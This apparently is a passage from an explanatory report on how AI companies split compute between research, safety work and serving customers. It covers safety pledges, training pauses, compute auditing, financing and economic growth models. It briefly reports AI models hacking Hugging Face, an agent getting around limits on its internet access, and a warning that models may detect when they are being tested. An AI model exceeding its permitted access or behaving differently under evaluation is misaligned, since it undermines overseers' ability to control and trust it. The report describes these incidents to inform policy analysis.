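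If safety gets 12% of AI-driven research and 6% of all research, AI-driven research can take at most half of the research compute. If it takes a quarter, safety gets 4% of the remaining compute. This gap could arise even if AI agents and Anthropic's staff chose their projects in the same way. The remaining compute presumably includes large training runs, and Infobae notes that safety research may need less compute than frontier training, so leaving those runs out would raise safety's share.

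At the first half's rate of spending, 6% of research compute would cost roughly $360 million over six months, or 4% of Anthropic's total compute bill. This assumes that the July week was typical, that safety work uses compute at the average price, and that the research heading in the accounts covers the same compute that Anthropic measured.

### Work that serves both aims

Much safety research also makes models more useful. For instance, a better way for a weak model to supervise a strong one might make the strong model both safer and easier to train. The safety share therefore depends on how a company classifies such work.

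In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a stricter rule than Anthropic's. They would count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. They admit many cases are borderline, and would allow some work with minimal side effects on capability to count as safety.

Suppose a company uses 100 units for research. Four go to pure safety work, two to work that mainly helps safety, five to work that helps safety and capability equally, and 89 to capability alone. Anthropic's rule would presumably give a safety share of 6%, and Dean and Larsen's rule would give 4%. A company that wanted to look good could count all the mixed work and report 11%, nearly triple the lowest figure, without changing how it uses its chips.

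Business Today points out that measuring compute also misses safety work that depends mostly on people's expertise. Publications are another possible measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds that safety's share of Anthropic's output has been falling, but notes that the company's capability teams may simply have started publishing more.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over the next four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to do the work. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly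 turned down its requests for chips.

OpenAI's promise would have been smaller than it sounded even if the company had kept it. The 20% applied to the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in mid-2023, and its compute has grown enormously since then. If a company's compute triples each year, 20% of this year's compute is less than 7% of next year's and about 2% of the following year's. OpenAI also didn't specify how much the team would get each year, so nobody could show in the first year that it had broken the promise.

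To make a useful pledge, a company would commit a percentage of the compute it actually uses each quarter, define which work counts, and let someone outside the company check. Anthropic's 6% has a clearer basis than the 20%, but it describes a single week and isn't a commitment. The figures also aren't directly comparable, since the 20% was a share of all compute and the 6% is a share of research compute.

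### What happens to the compute in a pause

Both companies paused some work in 2026. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI stopped training some of its models after it found that they had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at preparing its latest models for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.) OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

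Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises, for several weeks. The company also halted external cyber-security evaluations.

These pauses left a lot of research untouched. OpenAI's covered one type of training, so pretraining and most experiments could continue, and Anthropic's didn't cover lower-risk reinforcement learning. Both companies kept serving customers. OpenAI's next pause, in September, was much wider. Press Trust of India reported that, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. Research agents need tools to run code, so this would have stopped much of their work.

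Neither company appears to have said what it used the chips for in the meantime. Each could have used them to serve customers, run other experiments or do safety work, or left them idle, and how much a company loses by pausing depends heavily on which it chose.

Suppose the company with 1,000 units stops a training run that was using 100 of them for two weeks. The new model would have made the 700 serving units 20% more productive, so delaying it by two weeks costs the company about $54. If customers are waiting and the chips are suitable for serving, the company can earn $38 from them during the pause, which reduces the loss to about $15. If the chips sit idle, it loses the full $54. It may lose more if a rival releases a better model first.

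The chips could also go to experiments that improve the training run when it resumes. Then the research share wouldn't fall, and the pause might delay progress by less than two weeks. A training pause can give a company time to fix a dangerous model, but it won't necessarily slow the company's research.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for AI companies to slow down together and proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. According to thezvi, the prospectus makes clear that the other two would have to apply across the industry.

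The reason for waiting is the racing effect. Suppose two identical companies each expect research to win some of the other's customers, which raises k from 50% to 58%. At an effective discount rate of 60%, each chooses a research share of 59%. Because both do this, neither wins any customers, and both are worth about 12% less than if they had stayed at 29%. But a company that cut its share alone would fall behind and lose customers to the other.

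Anthropic made a similar argument in June, writing that a pause by one company would change which company led without giving governments and other companies time to decide what to do. It said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. A credible agreement would have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides, and companies in several countries would have to accept it.

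Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* reports that Amodei meant his plan to slow the improvement of models without giving up companies' commercial advantage or America's lead in AI. Companies could plausibly keep their commercial advantage, because a company that does less research can serve more customers. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, pacing cuts capability research from 66% of a company's compute to 20% and raises the share used for serving customers from 19% to 51%. In the square-root example, the same cut in research would reduce efficiency growth from 41% a year to 22%. The company would be worth about a fifth more with the lower research share at a discount rate of 60%, but a tenth less at 52%.

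### Whether anyone could check

An agreement would be worth little if companies could cheat. Anthropic warns that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a company secretly continuing could take the lead. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that compute is easier to check than most other inputs to AI research. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's examples of possible limits include reserving compute for safety and capping the share available to research agents.

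Dean and Larsen describe how such a check could work. Each company would log every job's chip-hours, user and chip type, then classify the job as capability work or other work. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it classed as other work. An outside auditor would verify the report. Customers' conversations that later became training data would count as capability work, because otherwise a company could collect training data and report it as serving customers.

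They don't think this basic version would work against a company determined to cheat, which might rent chips that never appear in the log or label capability research as safety research. With further measures, they believe auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company reporting 20% might be using 26%.

Limiting compute would slow research only if AI agents couldn't make up for it. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles the labour, progress doubles when the company also doubles its compute, but rises by only 46% when compute is fixed. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli argues that the true share is under half, because a company with more productive researchers will also buy them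 more compute. He concludes that this supports rules limiting research compute. However, his formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, and the evidence for that value is poor. If labour can replace compute more easily than he assumes, a limit would slow research by less.

### Objections to a slowdown

President Donald Trump called the fears about AI's risks "a hoax" and rejected new rules. If he is right about the risks, a slowdown would do little good beyond saving companies the cost of racing, and it would make customers wait longer for better AI.

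Other critics accept some of the danger but not the remedy. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, argued that AI companies would pace themselves safely. The pauses of 2026 give them some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work without an industry-wide agreement. But both did so after their models had caused or revealed specific problems. It is harder for a company to slow down before anything has gone wrong, when it would be giving customers to rivals in return for a benefit it can't demonstrate. (Altman also supported Amodei's general call, so the two disagree mainly about how to do it.)

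Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to make sure their models are safe. Research could then continue at full speed as long as each model passed. This approach is enough if evaluators can find the dangers in time. Anthropic's prospectus gives a reason to doubt that they can, because it warns that a model may detect when someone is testing it.

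Some also suspect that Anthropic would benefit from a limit. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggests that any market leader would want its competitors to stop trying to catch up, although it considers the company's leaders sincere. Whether a limit would protect the leader depends on its terms. If every company had to keep capability research to 20% of its compute, a company with more compute could still do more research than its rivals. A company that caught up mainly by copying would lose less from the limit, because copying needs fewer experiments.

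Some critics think that Anthropic is itself racing. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes a list by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. The list includes the company's heavy use of compute to speed up its own research and its decision to drop a commitment to slow down alone if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* also criticises that decision. Amodei replied with a list of costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, including delaying its Mythos model.

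Calvin's criticism doesn't show that coordinated pacing would fail. A company that believes in it could still race until the others agree, because slowing down alone would mean losing ground to rivals. But outsiders can't distinguish such a company from one that merely says it would slow down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says Anthropic would expect its figures to shift if companies coordinated on pacing. If companies did agree and the share of Anthropic's compute going to capability research hardly changed, that would be good evidence against Anthropic's sincerity.

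## What the split does to the company's growth

A company's revenue depends on how it divides its compute, how much compute it buys and what it can charge. If the company uses everything outside research to serve customers, its revenue in a year is

K × (1 − s) × A × u × p

Here K is the year's spending on compute, and A is the work a dollar of compute can do. Customers buy a fraction u of that work at p per unit.

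Because these factors multiply, research can succeed without adding much revenue. Suppose a company spends 50% more on compute, cuts its serving share from 70% to 63%, and raises efficiency by 40%. Its revenue grows by 89% if the price stays constant, but by only 51% if competition pushes the price down by 20%.

### Anthropic's fourteenfold rise

Anthropic's revenue was 14 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. The prospectus figures that Tom's Hardware reported divide this rise into three factors.

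| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | $2.33bn | $8.95bn | × 3.84 |
| Serving share, at most | 44% | 27% | × 0.61 |
| Revenue per serving dollar, at least | $1.14 | $6.84 | × 6.0 |
| Revenue | $1.16bn | $16.29bn | × 14 |

The extra compute alone would have raised revenue to about $4.5 billion. The move towards research and internal use cut it by 39%, but the sixfold rise in revenue per dollar spent on serving far outweighed this.

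On paper, Anthropic would have earned almost $27 billion if it had kept the serving share at 44%. But it would have done less research and would have had to sell 65% more work without lowering its prices.

The changes in the serving share and in revenue per serving dollar are less certain than their product, because the cost of revenue may include expenses other than compute. If those expenses were a fifth of the cost of revenue in 2025 and a twentieth in 2026, the serving share changed by a factor of 0.72 and revenue per serving dollar by a factor of 5.1. Net of partner fees and marketing, revenue per serving dollar rose about 5.4-fold.

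### What lies behind the factor of six

Revenue per serving dollar is A × u × p, and Anthropic doesn't publish any of the three. Very different histories of these factors would give the same revenue per serving dollar, as these invented ones do.

| | Mostly efficiency | Mostly demand |
|---|---|---|
| Work per dollar of compute in use (A) | × 4.0 | × 1.6 |
| Share of capacity sold (u) | × 1.5 | × 3.0 |
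| Price of a unit of work (p) | × 1.0 | × 1.25 |
| Revenue per serving dollar | × 6.0 | × 6.0 |

The difference matters for a forecast because a company that has sold all its capacity can't gain more from fuller use, but its efficiency can keep rising. In Anthropic's own explanation, fuller use plays a large part, since the company had bought its compute long before demand surged.

Even A isn't all due to a company's own research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work, presumably because of better-suited chips and serving software. If Anthropic's serving improved by the same amount, better models, higher prices and fuller use would account for the remaining factor of about 3.4.

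Research can also improve a model without raising revenue per dollar spent on serving. If a chip does two-thirds more tasks at 60% of the previous price per task, as may have happened with Opus 5.5, it brings in the same revenue as before. The company gains when the lower price attracts enough new work to fill more chips, or keeps customers who would have gone to a rival.

Still, research could have paid for itself even if it deserves little of the credit. If it contributed a factor of just 1.2 to the 6.0, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would have been about $2.7 billion lower without it, or $2.2 billion after partner fees and marketing. At that rate, it would take about 11 months to recover the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimated for training models in 2025. This is the return on the spending as a whole, and the last dollar of research could still have earned little.

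The breakdown may also understate research's contribution, because it compares Anthropic with its position a year earlier rather than with where it would be if it had stopped improving Claude while its rivals kept improving their models.

### How income and capital buy more compute

The company buys compute with income from customers and money from investors and lenders. It then divides the new compute between serving customers and research, and the cycle starts again.

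Sacra, which publishes data on private companies, reports that Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, after a compute bill of $18.8 billion. If Anthropic paid that bill in the same period it recorded the expense, each dollar of compute brought in about $1.35 after other costs. A company that saved this income to buy the next year's compute could increase its purchases by 35%.

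Actual growth has been much faster. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that compute spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It could grow this fast partly because it rents most of its compute and pays as capacity becomes available, so the revenue new chips bring in helps cover their cost.

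Outside capital lets a company do more research than its sales can pay for. Suppose a company earns $2, after other costs, for each dollar of compute it uses to serve customers. It spends $50 billion on serving and earns $100 billion, which leaves $50 billion for research. If investors add $40 billion, it can spend $90 billion on research, and its research share rises from 50% to 64%. For investors who want 30% a year, the extra research would have to make that $40 billion worth about $88 billion after three years.

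Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money this way so far. Mint reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. But the cash also helps Anthropic get long contracts, because suppliers will sign them only with customers they expect to pay.

Other companies have also borrowed on Anthropic's behalf. In November 2025, when its annual revenue was running at less than $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion building programme. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly that much debt to the programme and explains how the largest part works:

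1. A company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, in stages.
2. It buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the chips serve as collateral, and Broadcom, which supplies them, covers part of the remaining loss.

Broadcom's support covers $30 billion of the debt. Most of that pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without support pays 8.5%. Broadcom's support explains only part of the gap, because the supported lenders are also repaid first. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute.

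That conclusion depends on suppliers that benefit from the boom. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising $79.4 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Another $26 billion came from AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). These companies make AI chips, parts for them or cloud capacity, so some of the money will probably come back to them as sales. Their investment is therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's prospects than the same sum from investors that don't sell to the company.

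### Fixed and conditional commitments

Most of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments is due well into the future. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives $70.7 billion for the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion for the period to the end of 2030. If compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, Anthropic would spend about $101 billion in those 12 months, so it has already committed to roughly 70% of that.

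Anthropic's cash at the end of September, plus the money from the share sales, comes to about $237 billion, which covers just over half of the commitments to 2030. Sales or new capital would have to supply the other $215 billion, or about $50 billion a year. In the first nine months of 2026, the company's operations generated cash available for compute at a yearly rate of about $34 billion.

The contracts differ in what Anthropic would owe if demand fell.

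| Type of commitment | Example | What Anthropic would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum | Amazon, at least $110bn to 2036 | The minimum, even for chips it doesn't use |
| Payment on delivery | Nscale, up to $44.6bn into 2033 | The price of whatever Nscale delivers as agreed |
| Cancellable | SpaceX, up to $120.5bn into 2029 | Rent until the notice period ends |
| No fixed dollar amount | AMD, expected to exceed $20bn | An amount that depends on the capacity it takes |

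National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) points out that the published total leaves out another $150–175 billion under contracts without fixed dollar amounts. But the figure for SpaceX is a maximum. If Anthropic left at the first opportunity, it would pay rent until about the end of June 2027, and the rent from December 2026 until then would be at most about $22 billion.

A manager should check who controls each condition. Anthropic doesn't have to pay Nscale for capacity that arrives too late, but if the chips arrive on time and demand falls, only the right to cancel protects Anthropic.

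Companies need that protection because they order compute so far ahead. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO reveals the compute gamble that could sink any AI company* (2026), Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, explains that small changes in monthly growth compound into very different outcomes. Suppose a company expects demand to grow by 10% a month and orders 5.6 times its present compute for delivery in 18 months. If demand grew by 8% a month, the company would need only 4.0 times its present compute, and 28% of the order would be spare. At 12%, it would need 7.7 times and couldn't serve 28% of demand.

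When a company contracts for compute in advance, its research share depends partly on an old forecast of demand. Suppose a company has fixed contracts for $100 billion of compute. It plans to use $40 billion to serve customers, at $4 of revenue per dollar, and $60 billion for research. With other costs of $50 billion, it expects a profit of $10 billion. If demand turns out to be 30% lower, its revenue is $112 billion and it loses $38 billion. Cutting research would save nothing, because the company has to pay for the chips anyway. It may as well move the $12 billion of idle serving chips to research, unless it can rent them out. Its research share would then rise from 60% to 72%, even though it was losing money. If it could cancel the idle chips instead, the loss would shrink to $26 billion.

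Anthropic may find it harder than some rivals to rent out spare chips. Its largest named commitment is about $161 billion to rent TPUs, which fewer customers can use than Nvidia chips. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) quotes an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA who considers TPUs riskier to lease again for this reason. The contracts Anthropic can leave most easily are mostly for Nvidia chips.

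Weak sales would also make some of Anthropic's financing more expensive. The company can pay part of its rent to Broadcom with up to $42 billion of notes that convert into shares. The interest rate is normally 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue targets. The notes could then convert at 85% of the share price, which would give Broadcom about 18% more shares for the same debt.

### How far the growth could go

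*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were growing about as fast as any company of their size in history, or faster. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year.

In its prospectus, Anthropic estimates that the world's knowledge work was worth $40 trillion in 2025 and suggests this as the annual size of its market. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was running at $68 billion a year and had grown by 47% in three months. At that pace it would reach $40 trillion in just over four years.

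AI revenue almost certainly won't reach $40 trillion, because that is roughly what the work is worth at human prices. If AI did all of it at a tenth of the price, customers would pay $4 trillion, unless they wanted much more work done. OpenAI said that usage rose when it cut the prices of its cheaper models, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). But revenue rises only if usage grows enough to make up for the lower price. A 40% price cut raises revenue by 29% if the elasticity of demand is 1.5, but lowers it by 23% if the elasticity is 0.5.

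Chip supply also limits growth. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a company using 5% of the world's AI compute increased its use fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would be using all of it after about six and a half years. Its use could then grow no faster than the total. The total could grow faster, but yearly investment is already approaching $1 trillion, and Epoch AI thinks a large acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

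### Whether one company could outgrow the economy

Some people think that AI could remove the usual limits on a company's size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes the argument first for countries. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, an economy can use its output to make more labour, which produces more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger. In Forethought's simple model, output after t years is

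Y / (1 − k × Y × t)

where Y is output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate is proportional to output, so the larger of two separate economies pulls away. With k = 0.001, a leader that starts with 60% of the total does so as follows.

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
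| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The leader must start with more than half of the total, because otherwise the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. No company is near that size, so Forethought adds two steps. A company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which would give it nearly all of the world's cognitive labour. Then, before anyone caught up, it would have to gain control of more than half of the world's physical capital, meaning factories, machines and other equipment.

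Forethought puts the existing stock of this capital at about $400 trillion. All of Anthropic's cash after its share sales would buy less than 0.1% of it. Forethought makes the generous assumption that a company acquires $1 trillion of capital and keeps its lead for another nine months. The company's capital would have to double every month over those months to reach $512 trillion.

Physical work makes this very unlikely. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* estimates that an economy with free labour could double roughly once a year. At that rate, $1 trillion becomes $1.7 trillion in nine months, and reaching $400 trillion takes more than eight and a half years. More AI workers may not help much. An economist interviewed in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* argues that adding engineers to an assembly line speeds up its improvement only to a point, and that even an infinite number of them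 could make only so much progress in five minutes.

The company's lead would therefore have to last for years, and copying makes that doubtful. A participant in an online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. Open-weight models were only about four months behind in May 2026. Forethought expects copying to be less of a problem for a company than for a country, because a company can more easily refuse sales that would help its rivals. But the company needs income to buy physical capital, and others can learn from the models it sells. It could sell an older model and keep the best for itself, though it would earn less.

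Rivals would also reduce what the company could charge. Suppose an American AI company tells workers in a German factory how to make better robots. It can demand most of the gain if it has no competitors, but if several companies offer similar AI, the factory's owners may keep both the robots and most of the gain.

Forethought concludes that a company outgrowing the world is plausible but unlikely. It later added that the company's AI might be much better than Forethought had first assumed, which would make rapid doubling more plausible. A government would have strong reasons to intervene long before the company owned half of the world's factories. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), an essay by an Oxford economist, treats extreme concentration of the world economy as a tail risk, an improbable outcome with very serious consequences. Forethought acknowledges that most economists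 don't expect even human-level AI to speed up growth significantly.

This possibility is a poor reason for a manager to give research a larger share of compute today, because it requires a monopoly that no AI company has and machines that nobody can yet build.

### Signs that research isn't feeding growth

A company that keeps buying chips and gaining customers can grow quickly for years even if its research adds little. The breakdown into factors can reveal this. If revenue rises only as fast as serving compute through two or three new models, research may only be keeping the company level with its rivals. The research may still be worth paying for, but this pattern is a reason to question plans that assume it will increase revenue per chip.

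Changes in the price of compute can distort this test. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell in the third quarter of 2026, but if its short-term capacity cost at least 52% more than compute under long contracts, its revenue per unit of compute didn't fall. Managers should therefore calculate revenue per chip-hour as well as per dollar of compute.

Existing customers' spending is another useful check, because a better model should lead them to buy more. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's revenue in the 12 months to September 2026 was about 13 times its revenue in the 12 months before. The ninefold growth in existing customers' spending would account for about two-thirds of that increase, if both figures cover the same customers. Some of these customers may have found more uses for a model they already had, so the company should check whether their spending rises after each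 release.

A company should also worry if it needs more outside money each year to keep the same research share. Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter is weak evidence of this, because the loss included about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations, according to The Tribune. Its operations generated about $2.7 billion in cash that quarter. A stronger warning would be several quarters of negative cash flow while research spending rose and existing customers bought no more than before.

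## What the split does to the wider economy

When a company moves compute from serving customers to research, the economy gets less AI work this year. That research may later make AI labour cheaper, including the AI labour that other companies sell. The effect on the economy therefore includes more than the gains and losses that each company expects for itself.

### How company choices add up

Suppose five equal companies each make a different discovery that raises efficiency by 10%. If they keep their discoveries secret, AI labour becomes 10% more productive. If half of each gain also reaches the other four companies, the increase is about 34%. But if all five make the same discovery, sharing adds nothing, and four of them have repeated work for no benefit to the economy.

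Sharing can also make progress accelerate when no company could achieve this alone. Burtsev shows this by extending his model to several companies. On his measure, progress amplifies itself if the score is above one. Suppose five companies each score 0.4 alone, and half of each company's effect also reaches each of the others. The industry then scores 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.2. Each company could truthfully report that its own feedback loop was well below the threshold, even though the industry was above it.

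Moving compute from serving to research also affects prices more when every company does it. If one company cuts its serving compute from 700 units to 600, its customers may find capacity elsewhere, and the price of AI work hardly changes. If all five companies make the same cut, supply falls by 14% and, with an elasticity of demand of 1.5, the price rises by about 11%. The higher price makes serving more profitable, which discourages the companies from moving more compute to research.

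### Four models of growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage in two centuries of automation. They start from an older model in which machines take over a share α of the tasks in production. If technology improves at a rate g, output per person grows in the long run at

g / (1 − α)

If g is 1% a year, raising α from a third to a half increases growth from 1.5% to 2%. The model also predicts that the owners of machines will get a rising share of income. But both growth and that share were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, despite a great deal of automation.

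One economic model assumes that tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Automation makes some goods cheap, so people spend a larger share of their income on whatever still needs human work. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and workers still earn about two-thirds of total income even when almost every task is automated.

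Automating research has a stronger effect on growth than automating production. If machines do all the work of producing goods, growth keeps speeding up but stays finite. If they do all the research, income in the model becomes infinite within a finite time. Automating half of the tasks in both can also make income infinite within a finite time, if tasks are easier to substitute for one another and technology has a strong enough effect on output.

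*GATE*, by Epoch AI, models in more detail how society divides its resources. An imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital. More compute lets AI do more kinds of work and supply more labour for each kind, so investment can produce labour. But expanding quickly is expensive, because the cost of adding chips rises faster than the number added.

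The model by Davidson and colleagues, which links fields of research, allows AI to do research, unlike the current version of *GATE*.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers a later stage, when AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough compute. Compute is then the scarce input, and society divides it between producing goods and doing science. He assumes that total compute grows at a given rate.

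| Model | What it divides | Does AI do research? | What limits growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | Machines and people among tasks | In some versions | Tasks that still need people |
| *GATE* | Output among consumption, chips, research and other capital | No | The cost of expanding quickly |
| Davidson and colleagues | AI and human labour among production and several fields of research | Yes | Ideas becoming harder to find |
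| Restrepo | Compute between production and science | Yes | The growth of compute |

The last column explains why Davidson and colleagues can get explosive growth and Restrepo can't. In their model, extra output buys more compute, and research makes that compute cheaper. In his, output grows only as fast as compute and science allow, and nothing the economy does can make compute grow faster. (Both papers have links to Anthropic. Restrepo sits on its economic advisory council, and Anton Korinek, one of Davidson's co-authors, now works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research beforehand.)

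### How 13% could be enough

Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive if AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector of the economy, including research. Automating 8% would double long-run growth, so the effect rises steeply as automation approaches 13%.

A simplified version with one kind of research helps to explain why the threshold is so low. Let w be labour's share of income and f the share of tasks that AI does. R is the percentage by which technology eventually improves if research effort stays 1% higher. Now give the economy 1% more machines, including chips. Production rises directly by (1 − w) + f × w per cent, because AI now does part of labour's work. Research effort rises by f per cent, which eventually adds f × R per cent through better technology. If the total is above 1%, output has grown by a larger percentage than the machines that produced it, so reinvesting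 it makes growth accelerate. This happens when

f > w / (w + R)

If labour gets 60% of income, the threshold is 67% when R is 0.3, 38% when R is 1 and 13% when R is 4. The result at R = 4 matches the full model's, but it doesn't reproduce that model's calculation, which involves several linked fields. But a low threshold requires high returns to research. In their data, returns are highest in hardware, where automating a task counts for about ten times as much as in final production.

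Davidson and colleagues point out that an economy just above the threshold could still take many decades to reach the explosive stage. But when they assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, they get a singularity within six years.

### Testing the result against bottlenecks

Both results assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is one, so slow human work never holds back the rest. To see how much the results depend on this assumption, suppose AI takes over 13% of the tasks in producing goods, and the people who did them move to other tasks. The table compares output with its level before automation.

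| AI labour compared with the human labour it replaced | Output if σ is 1 | Output if σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 10 times | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.77 | 1.32 |
| 1 million times | 6.80 | 1.32 |

At σ = 0.5, the first tenfold increase in AI labour is useful, but the next hundredfold increase adds less than 2% to output. Even a millionfold increase would raise output by at most about a third. If some research tasks still need people, extra AI labour has diminishing returns in research too, so the feedback loop weakens as AI labour grows. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Jones and Tonetti on how such bottlenecks gradually slow AI-driven growth.

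They answer that AI may keep taking over new tasks fast enough to offset this. At σ = 0.5, automating a tenth of the remaining human tasks each year would raise the ceiling on output by about 23% a year. That is extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but it is steady growth rather than an explosion. For the ceiling to rise at an accelerating rate, AI would have to take over a larger fraction of the remaining tasks each year, even though the last ones are probably the hardest. Reaching the 13% therefore would not make growth self-sustaining.

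Research may also be hard to divide among many workers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that standard growth models assume each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. That assumption fails for a project with 20 separate tasks, where 20 researchers can work at once but another 20 would have little to do. According to the article, a technological explosion is still probable if AI automates research.

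The 13% figure also depends on equal automation in every sector, which is unlikely. Benjamin Jones (2025), one of Aghion's co-authors, models each field of research separately. AI's effect on a field depends on the share of its tasks that AI does, how productive AI is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. All three can favour software while patient trials hold back cancer research. The average share of automated tasks could then reach 13% without the economy growing as much as predicted.

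### Is broad automation worth more than research?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that AI will create more value by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy than through research. They disagree with the heads of AI companies, such as Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who emphasise what AI will do for science.

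They argue that research and development accounts for only about 20% of past growth in labour productivity, according to the summary in *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They also argue that a researcher's job requires working independently, handling images as well as text, and keeping track of a long project. By the time AI can do all of that, it should be able to do most other jobs too, and those jobs are worth far more in total.

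The usual reply is that AI research differs from most research because it improves the labour that every other industry will use. A better drug helps the patients who need it, whereas a cheaper way to run AI reduces the cost of designing drugs, keeping accounts and writing software.

Both arguments can be right. Suppose AI labour would be worth $1 trillion a year if all of it did ordinary work, and companies use 5% of it to improve AI. The other 95% produces $950 billion, so most of the value comes from broad automation. But if the research makes AI labour 20% more productive, it adds $190 billion a year, while companies give up only $50 billion of ordinary work. Erdil and Barnett's argument is about total value, but a company choosing its research share needs to know the return on the next unit of compute, and even a very high total for ordinary work doesn't show that the next unit should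 go there.

The reply is weaker if research mainly produces AI that is better at research. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing between narrow and broad capability. In the example, if only a quarter of the efficiency gain carried over to ordinary work, research would add $47.5 billion a year and take just over a year to recover its cost.

The argument about timing is also open to doubt, since AI can speed up research without doing a researcher's whole job. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development by the company's own measure, while AI had not taken over a quarter of all other work. But AI had not fully automated research either. In October, Epoch AI concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research, though it would claim otherwise.

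*GATE* gives some support to Erdil and Barnett, because the economy it models grows even though AI does no research. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, likewise conclude that fully automating production would have dramatic effects by itself. Neither result shows that automating research would add little, and *GATE* can't test this because it leaves that automation out.

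### What companies leave out of the calculation

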